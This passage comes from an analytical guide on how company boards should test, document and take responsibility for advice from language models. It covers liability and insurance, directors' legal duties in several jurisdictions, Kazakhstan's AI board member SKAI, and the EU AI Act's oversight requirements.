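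At the meeting, the chair reads out the estimates without names before anyone argues for a position. If five directors put the chance that the customer stays at 45%, 55%, 60%, 75% and 85%, the board can see that its members disagree and that even the highest estimate is below the model's 90%. The gap between the middle estimate of 60% and the model's estimate amounts to $24 million a year in expected revenue. If the directors had seen the model's estimate first, they might all have written down something close to it.

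The chair should also ask whether any director has already consulted a chatbot about the deal, since that director's estimate may not be independent. The discussion also needs enough time on the agenda. The pathology experts' errors grew under time pressure, and a board that reaches the item ten minutes before directors have to leave is under similar pressure.

**Management discloses what it gave the model.** The second part of the pack should include the exact question, a list of the documents supplied, the model's name and version, and how many times management asked, so the board knows if a favourable answer was one of several and the others were unfavourable. The most useful item may be a list of what management left out, such as a consultant's critical report or the contract with the largest customer. Management must compile this list itself, but a director can check it by asking the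 finance chief and the lawyers separately what they have written about the deal.

**Someone outside management questions the model.** An independent director or outside adviser gets access to the same model and documents a few days before the meeting. To provide effective challenge, this person needs enough expertise and standing to be taken seriously. They add any missing documents, ask the model for the strongest case against the deal and run the language-model tests described earlier, such as changing a decisive fact.

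The questioner then brings the board only objections that somebody can check. In the experiment by Chiang, Lu and colleagues, an AI devil's advocate seemed to help groups judge when to rely on a recommendation, but those groups were not boards. For a very large deal, a human adviser whose fee does not depend on the deal closing could provide a second opinion.

**Before voting, the directors agree on a specific fact that would change their minds.** In this case it might be "We will not go ahead unless the customer agrees in writing to give up its right to cancel." Someone should be able to establish the fact before the company signs. A vague condition, such as "We will reconsider if the strategic logic weakens", does not commit the directors to anything.

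If the directors cannot think of a fact that would change their minds about the deal, they have probably stopped weighing the evidence. Naming one in advance also makes it harder to explain away bad news later, when the company has spent months on the deal and the chief executive has told the press about it.

**The company secretary logs overrides and later scores them.** Most boards will never reject enough whole recommendations to learn from them, but they can record where they departed from the model's estimates. Suppose the board uses 60% for the customer because one director knows that the customer's head of purchasing has been talking to a competitor. The log should contain both estimates, the reason, and the date when the company will know the answer. It should also record when directors disagreed with the model but went along with it, because otherwise the board will learn about its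 mistaken overrides but not its mistaken deference. A lawyer should advise on how to keep these notes, since an opponent in a lawsuit might obtain them.

Once the company knows the outcome, it can score both estimates by squared error, as in its tests of the model's forecasts. It can then add up the scores over several deals, since one result proves nothing. By luck alone, the board's estimate would beat the model's in at least 15 of 20 unrelated overrides only about 2% of the time.

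The reasons in the log may be as useful as the scores. If overrides based on specific information usually turn out well and those based on a general feeling do not, the board can keep making the first kind and question the second. For frequent, low-cost decisions, a company can also do what the car-parts retailer did and follow employees' overrides in some randomly chosen cases while ignoring them in others. A retailer could do this with stock orders and find out within months which of its buyers' overrides make money, though no board would do it with acquisitions.

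## Who is responsible when the advice is wrong

A board can follow a careful procedure and still act on bad advice. If the advice came from a lawyer or valuer, the company may be able to recover some of its loss from them. If it came from a language model, the company will usually bear the whole loss, and its directors may have to explain why they relied on the model.

### Human and AI advisers compared

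| | Lawyer | Management consultant | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can directors ask for reasons? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the reasons may not reflect how it produced the answer |
| Can a court question the adviser? | Yes, within the limits of client confidentiality | Yes | No |
| Can the company sue? | Yes | Yes, usually up to an agreed limit | Only the supplier, whose terms exclude most claims |
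| Is there insurance for bad advice? | Often compulsory | Usually | Rarely |
| Can a regulator stop the adviser from practising? | Yes | No | No |

Suppliers of language models write their terms so that users bear the risk of their own decisions. In its consumer terms as of late 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT "as is" and told users not to treat its answers as a substitute for professional advice. Outside Europe, it limited its liability to $100 or the fees the user had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was higher, so a director paying $20 a month could recover at most $240.

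Business customers usually get somewhat better terms. Suppliers often promise to defend a customer against copyright claims over a model's output, but make no such promise about bad advice. They also commonly cap their liability at a year's fees, so a company that pays $60,000 a year and loses $40 million on an acquisition would recover very little, even if it could prove the supplier was at fault.

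Legislation does not fill this gap. New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. But they compensate individuals for harm such as injury or damage to personal property, so a company could not use them to recover its losses on a deal. Suppliers may face other kinds of claims. *Mobley v. Workday*, for example, may settle whether job applicants can hold a software supplier liable for discrimination.

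Human advisers limit their liability too. Consultants' contracts usually cap what a client can claim, and investment banks often require the client to cover their legal costs if someone sues over the deal. Management consultants don't need a licence, so they can't lose one as a lawyer can. The difference in accountability between a language model and a lawyer is therefore large. It is smaller for a strategy consultant, though a consultant can still be called as a witness and has a reputation to protect.

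A company cannot pass the blame to its software either. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$800.

### Deloitte Australia's refund

In one well-known case, a human adviser did answer for errors made by AI. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte Australia for about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who fail to meet their obligations. After the department published Deloitte's report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation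 from a court judgment.

In October 2025 the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, and Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The firm maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations.

The department got a partial refund of the fee because it had a contract with a firm that cared about its reputation and wanted more government work. If its own staff had produced the same report with a chatbot subscription, it would have had nobody to ask for a refund. But nobody had to show that the report had caused any loss, and the firm's accountability did not prevent the errors, which an outsider found after publication.

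A board that hires an adviser partly to have someone accountable for the advice should ask whether the adviser uses AI and who checks the output. It can also use the contract to require the adviser to disclose AI use and pay compensation for errors.

### What insurers exclude

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays legal costs and damages when someone sues directors over their decisions. Traditional policies contain no terms about AI, so they generally cover a claim over an AI-assisted decision like any other. Some insurers have begun to change this. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including D&O. It removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI, by any person or organisation.

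A court that read that wording literally could deny directors cover for an ordinary acquisition dispute because someone had used a chatbot to summarise the contracts. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time.

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The exclusions apply to general liability insurance, which covers harms such as injury, property damage and defamation, so they matter more for a company's chatbots than for its board's decisions.

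Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla, a Canadian company backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. The insurer first has to measure the system's normal performance. It can do this for a chatbot that answers thousands of similar questions, but advice on a single acquisition provides little to measure, which makes it hard to validate and to insure.

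Exclusions are optional and vary, so a board has to read its own policy to know what it covers. *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026), a guide from the US law firm Goodwin, advises companies to confirm that their D&O insurance adequately covers AI-related claims. The best time to check is before renewal, while the company can still negotiate the wording or change insurer.

### Directors' duties in Delaware

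Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors decided in good faith, on an informed basis and without a conflict of interest, and do not hold them liable just because a decision turned out badly. A shareholder who alleges carelessness has to show gross negligence. Most companies' charters also protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty.

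Directors are therefore unlikely to be held liable simply because an AI system gave them a wrong answer. The risk is greater if they accepted the answer without checking it and cannot show that they were informed.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's company law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. The same protection applies when directors rely on any other "person", if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

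A chatbot fits this wording badly, since it is not an officer, an employee or a person. A director might argue that its output is a company record, but Goodwin points out that raw AI output comes from outside the controls that make company records reliable. More fundamentally, the firm argues that the protection assumes someone is accountable for the information. Directors can vet and question an officer or an expert, who owes duties and has a career at stake. Goodwin therefore recommends treating AI output as one input among several and testing it before use. No Delaware court appears to have decided whether the protection covers reliance on AI output.

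The protection in section 141(e) is more likely to apply if an officer takes responsibility for the analysis. Suppose the finance chief uses a language model to value a target, checks the result and presents it to the board as her own recommendation. The directors are then relying on an officer, as the section allows. If she tells them that she pasted in the model's answer without checking it, the directors can hardly claim to have relied on her expertise.

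Directors also have to question the people who advise them. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had approved the company's sale at $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. They relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chairman, Jerome Van Gorkom, and did not ask how he had arrived at the price. Delaware's Supreme Court found them grossly negligent and held that section 141(e) did not protect them. A board that accepted an AI valuation without asking how the model had produced it would be in a similar position.

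### Directors' duties in the UK and the EU

In the UK, section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a director to exercise independent judgement. Directors may still take advice, including from AI, but they must decide for themselves whether to follow it. A director who always voted in line with a model's recommendations would probably breach this duty, even if the recommendations were good.

Section 174 requires directors to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence. They must show the skill reasonably expected of anyone in that role, and must also use any extra knowledge and experience they have. A former head of data science would therefore have to examine a model's forecast more critically than a colleague with no technical background. But the colleague could not use ignorance of AI as an excuse for failing to ask basic questions. The UK has no statutory business judgment rule,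 although its courts are generally reluctant to second-guess honest commercial decisions.

EU countries have their own company laws, and some, including Germany, have their own versions of the rule. According to Board Agenda, Maria Lucia Passador and Maria Lillà Montagnani of Bocconi University in Milan have proposed protecting only directors who question AI tools, insist on being able to trace how the tools reached their results, and document why they relied on them.

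This would give directors a strong reason to check AI advice. It could also backfire, because some directors would decide by instinct or secretly use a chatbot if using AI meant having to prove more in court. Requiring directors to document why they relied on any important source, human or AI, would avoid this. Traceability is also too much to demand of a large language model, so directors can realistically ask only for the documents behind each factual claim.

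### *ASIC v Bekier*

The fullest court discussion of directors' use of AI comes from a case about money-laundering risks rather than AI. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, sued 11 former directors and executives of the casino operator Star Entertainment over their handling of those risks. Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court gave judgment on March 5, 2026.

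The non-executive directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when some important papers arrived only minutes beforehand. Lee had little sympathy, and cited an earlier ruling that a board can control the information it receives. He wrote that a board pack used to be a modest bundle of papers but now resembles "an electronic publishing project", according to the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *AI and board reporting*. Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context* quotes a harsher phrase, "Brobdingnagian electronic document dumps masquerading as board packs".

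According to *The unread board pack* (2026), by the Australian law firm Maddocks, Lee saw considerable potential for AI to assist directors, but said that summaries are no substitute for carefully reading and questioning board papers. He said that boards should adopt formal policies on AI instead of tolerating "shadow" use, and that management must supply papers that directors can digest without needing AI to summarise them.

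These remarks do not bind other courts, because the decision did not depend on them. No director was held liable for using AI, and ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* lists no breaches involving it.

The outcome depended on whether executives had told the board about serious risks. Lee found that Matthias Bekier, the former chief executive, had failed to deal properly with a report from the accounting firm KPMG on weaknesses in Star's controls against money laundering. He had also failed to tell the board enough about customers using Chinese bank cards to get money for gambling, which the card company prohibited. Paula Martin, the former chief legal and risk officer, had failed to inform the board properly about a gambling promoter and had been involved in misleading Star's bank about the cards.

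In June, the court fined Bekier A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years, as ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* reports. It fined Martin A$400,000 and banned her for seven years. Both appealed in July, according to Mondaq's *Star Ruling Highlights Corporate Governance Hazards*, and in August Martin won a suspension of her fine until the appeal is decided. Two other executives had admitted breaches in 2025.

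Lee dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors, and ASIC did not appeal. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that the directors were entitled to rely on Bekier and Martin to alert them to serious risks. Some of the information was in the board packs, but it was sometimes buried in appendices or understated in the chief executive's reports. The directors had no good reason to distrust management.

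AI summaries could weaken this defence. Suppose a warning about a major customer appears only in an appendix on page 412. If a director's AI tool flags it, the director has been warned and has to follow up. Mondaq's *Governance Accountability After ASIC v Bekier & Ors* notes that relying on management without asking questions becomes harder to defend once warning signs appear. If the tool misses the warning and the director read only the summary, the director can no longer claim to have relied solely on management, because he or she also relied on a tool that had no duty to report anything. No court has yet considered either situation.

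Australia's business judgment rule might not protect directors who never learned of a risk because a summary left it out, since they made no decision about it. According to Mondaq, the rule protects only a conscious decision to act or not to act, and does not cover continuing supervision.

Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (*The role of AI in corporate governance*, 2026) say that the Australian duty of care is personal and cannot be delegated. They recommend that managers disclose how they used AI to prepare board papers, and that directors disclose how they used it to read them. Otherwise, one model may summarise the company's records for the board pack and another may summarise the pack for a director, each leaving out some caveats.

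### Whether directors could have a duty to use AI

Some academics go further and argue that directors already have a duty to use AI, according to Maddocks. The best precedent is an American shipping case, *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings and lost the coal barges they were towing when a storm hit. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a useful new device.

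Hand later expressed the idea as a formula. It is negligent not to take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a company is buying a business with 4,000 contracts. Having AI search them all for clauses that let customers cancel, as well as having lawyers read the main ones, costs $20,000. It reduces the chance of missing a clause worth $5 million from 3% to 1%. The search prevents an average loss of 0.02 × $5 million = $100,000, five times its cost, so leaving it out would be negligent under the formula.

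Courts do not usually apply this formula to directors' business decisions, and in Delaware a shareholder would still have to show gross negligence. Lee's remark that directors should receive papers they can digest without AI weighs against a general duty to use it. We also have no good evidence yet that boards that use AI make better decisions, whereas a radio could plainly warn a tug's crew of a storm.

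A duty to use AI seems most likely to develop first for narrow tasks that AI demonstrably does better than people, such as searching thousands of contracts. The evidence would have to show that the search catches clauses people miss, and how often. A duty to ask a language model whether to make an acquisition is much less likely, because nobody can show that its recommendations are usually right.

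### SKAI, an AI system with a vote

In autumn 2025 the government of Kazakhstan appointed an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board of the country's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, as an independent director with a vote. The government is the only shareholder of the fund, which owns stakes in much of the country's oil, gas, transport and telecommunications industries. Few other large organisations have gone as far in giving AI a formal role on their boards.

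According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI is meant to make governance more transparent and decisions better informed. It is based on a Kazakh language model and analyses regulations, the fund's internal documents and board decisions going back to 2008. It runs on a supercomputer owned by one of the fund's companies.

SKAI first took part in a board meeting in October 2025, chaired by Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov. According to the official account, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), it mainly contributed statistics. It reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen 75% from a year earlier, to 721 billion tenge. The account also lists 414 contracts between the fund and 516 producers in the earlier period. This is almost certainly wrong, since it would mean fewer contracts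 than suppliers, but the account does not show whether SKAI or the press office made the mistake.

The fund's chief executive told Birchall that SKAI "voted on all the items" at that meeting. By January 2026 it had attended six meetings of three to seven items each, so it had cast between 18 and 42 votes. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) quotes the fund's head of digitalisation as saying that SKAI gives an opinion on every item and had voted in favour of practically all of them, as had the other directors.

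SKAI has probably not changed many outcomes, since it agrees with the other directors almost every time. It may have improved the discussion before the votes, but the fund has published nothing that would let outsiders judge. Because SKAI draws on the board's past decisions, it may also tend to recommend what the board would have done anyway. Its independence is also doubtful, since the government owns the fund and BAQ.KZ reports that the underlying model belongs to a government ministry.

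The financial regulator objected to the appointment. In January 2026, an association of minority shareholders published the regulator's reply to its questions, which TASS quotes in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*. The company law allows only a human being (a "natural person") to be a director, and the regulator said that this applies to every joint-stock company, including state-owned ones. It added that an independent director needs professional judgement and personal responsibility.

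The fund had relied on a separate law that governs it, under which its shareholder elects the board. In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, the Kazakh lawyer Ospanov (2025) argues that this law determines who elects the directors but does not change who is eligible. Ospanov also asks who would sign for SKAI in a written ballot, and whether its vote would count towards the minimum number needed. People have to upload SKAI's documents and set up its participation, although the law forbids directors to delegate their work. Ospanov advises investors dealing with the fund to seek written promises of compensation in case a court overturns a decision because SKAI took part.

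SKAI was still on the board in mid-2026, but a draft share-listing document for the state railway, HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, described it more modestly, as an additional member "on a pilot basis". Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* web page also lists it as a member. The pilot's future is uncertain because it has lost its main public advocate. Nurlan Zhakupov, who as chief executive had called the appointment "a quantum leap", was arrested and charged with corruption in November 2026. Reuters' *Kazakhstan appoints ex-Astana mayor to head sovereign wealth fund after corruption arrests* reports that the government appointed a successor on December 1. No reports connect the case with SKAI.

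Delaware and Australia also require directors to be human. A company can still include AI in its board meetings as an observer without a vote. International Holding Company (IHC), an investment group in Abu Dhabi, did this in 2024 with a system called Aiden Insight. IHC says the system analyses data, assesses risks, monitors compliance and offers insights during meetings. A second version attended the meeting on first-quarter 2025 results and made strategic recommendations, according to Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone*.

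An AI system without a vote does not count toward the minimum attendance for a meeting, and nobody can challenge a decision on the grounds that the system voted. It may still influence the directors as much as a system with a vote. In practice, an observer whose recommendations the board always followed would have more power than a voting member whom the other directors ignored. Whether or not the system votes, only the human directors can be sued or disqualified.

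### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to choose job applicants or assess individuals' creditworthiness. A system that advises a board on an acquisition would not normally be high-risk, so this part of the Act matters mainly for decisions that boards delegate to others in the company.

Article 14 of the Act requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, a company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

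These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for purposes such as hiring and lending, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules. Qualified reviewers did not prevent unfair discrimination in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, so employers should use the extra time to test whether their own reviewers do.

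Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already restricts decisions that are made solely by automated means and significantly affect people. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A company therefore cannot avoid the restriction just by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends.

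### Confidentiality and prompts as evidence

A director who pastes a confidential board paper into a personal chatbot account may expose it to the supplier's staff, to hackers or to an opponent in court. Goodwin describes a copyright case in which a US court ordered a major AI company to preserve users' conversations, including ones they had deleted. The order did not cover business customers or those whose contracts prevented the supplier from storing conversations. Goodwin therefore recommends that directors use only systems their own company controls, under contracts that forbid the supplier from training on the company's data and set a date for deleting it.

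Legal advice can also lose its legal protection if someone puts it into a chatbot. US courts first considered the question in February 2026 and reached different results. In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant had used a public AI tool on his own initiative. The court held that the resulting documents were not protected, partly because the tool was not a lawyer and its terms allowed the supplier to share users' data. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman representing herself had used AI, but the court protected her questions and the answers.

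Goodwin explains that two protections were involved. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communication with a lawyer and is generally lost when the client shares that communication with any outsider, while protection for work prepared for a lawsuit is lost only if the work reaches an opponent. A board seeking legal advice on a merger usually depends on attorney-client privilege, so the safest course is to have the company's lawyers direct any use of AI on legal questions and to document that they did.

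Even when directors use an approved system, their prompts can become evidence. Sharry and colleagues advise treating AI conversations like emails, which courts can order a company to hand over. If a director tests a proposed acquisition by asking a model for the strongest reasons it will fail, and it does fail, a shareholder's lawyer might present the answer as proof that the board knew the risks. The director can reduce this danger by stating the purpose in the prompt, for example "We are testing this proposal before the board votes", and by noting how the board dealt with the serious objections.

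Deleting everything is not a good solution. A company that deletes records just after something goes wrong may appear to be destroying evidence, so Goodwin recommends a fixed deletion schedule that stops automatically when a lawsuit is likely. Deletion may also fail to remove the answer, since someone may have repeated it elsewhere, as Krafton's chief executive did.

### What a board should record

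Lawyers generally want boards to keep fewer documents, but anyone checking AI advice needs to know how it was obtained. Goodwin warns against keeping a full transcript alongside the approved minutes, because an opponent could use differences between them to argue that the minutes hide something. A transcript may also make directors less willing to speak frankly. A short record of how the board used the advice avoids most of this risk.

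| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Tool | The model's name and version, the date, and whether it ran on a company-approved system |
| Question | The exact wording, who wrote it and how many times they asked |
| Inputs | The documents supplied, and any important ones left out |
| Checks | Who tested the output, what they found and what they corrected |
| The board's reasons | Why the directors accepted the advice or departed from it |

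The first four items can go in a file that the company secretary keeps, with a reference in the minutes. The board's reasons belong in the minutes themselves, because they are the best evidence that the directors used their own judgement. "The board considered the AI analysis and approved the proposal" would be nearly useless as evidence. For the $180 million acquisition described earlier, the minutes might read:

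> The board considered the finance chief's proposal to buy the company for up to $180 million. The proposal drew on a language model's analysis, and the secretary's file contains details of the model, the question and the documents. An independent director who had not worked on the proposal checked the analysis and found that it omitted the largest customer's right to cancel if ownership changes. The directors did not accept the model's estimate of a 90% chance that this customer would stay, because nobody had yet spoken to the customer. They approved the purchase on condition that the customer first gives up, in writing, its right to cancel.

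The secretary should write this at the time, since a court is likely to give little weight to reasons directors put together after a dispute begins. If AI drafts the minutes, someone who attended the meeting has to check them. Goodwin warns that these tools can attribute remarks to the wrong person or invent them.
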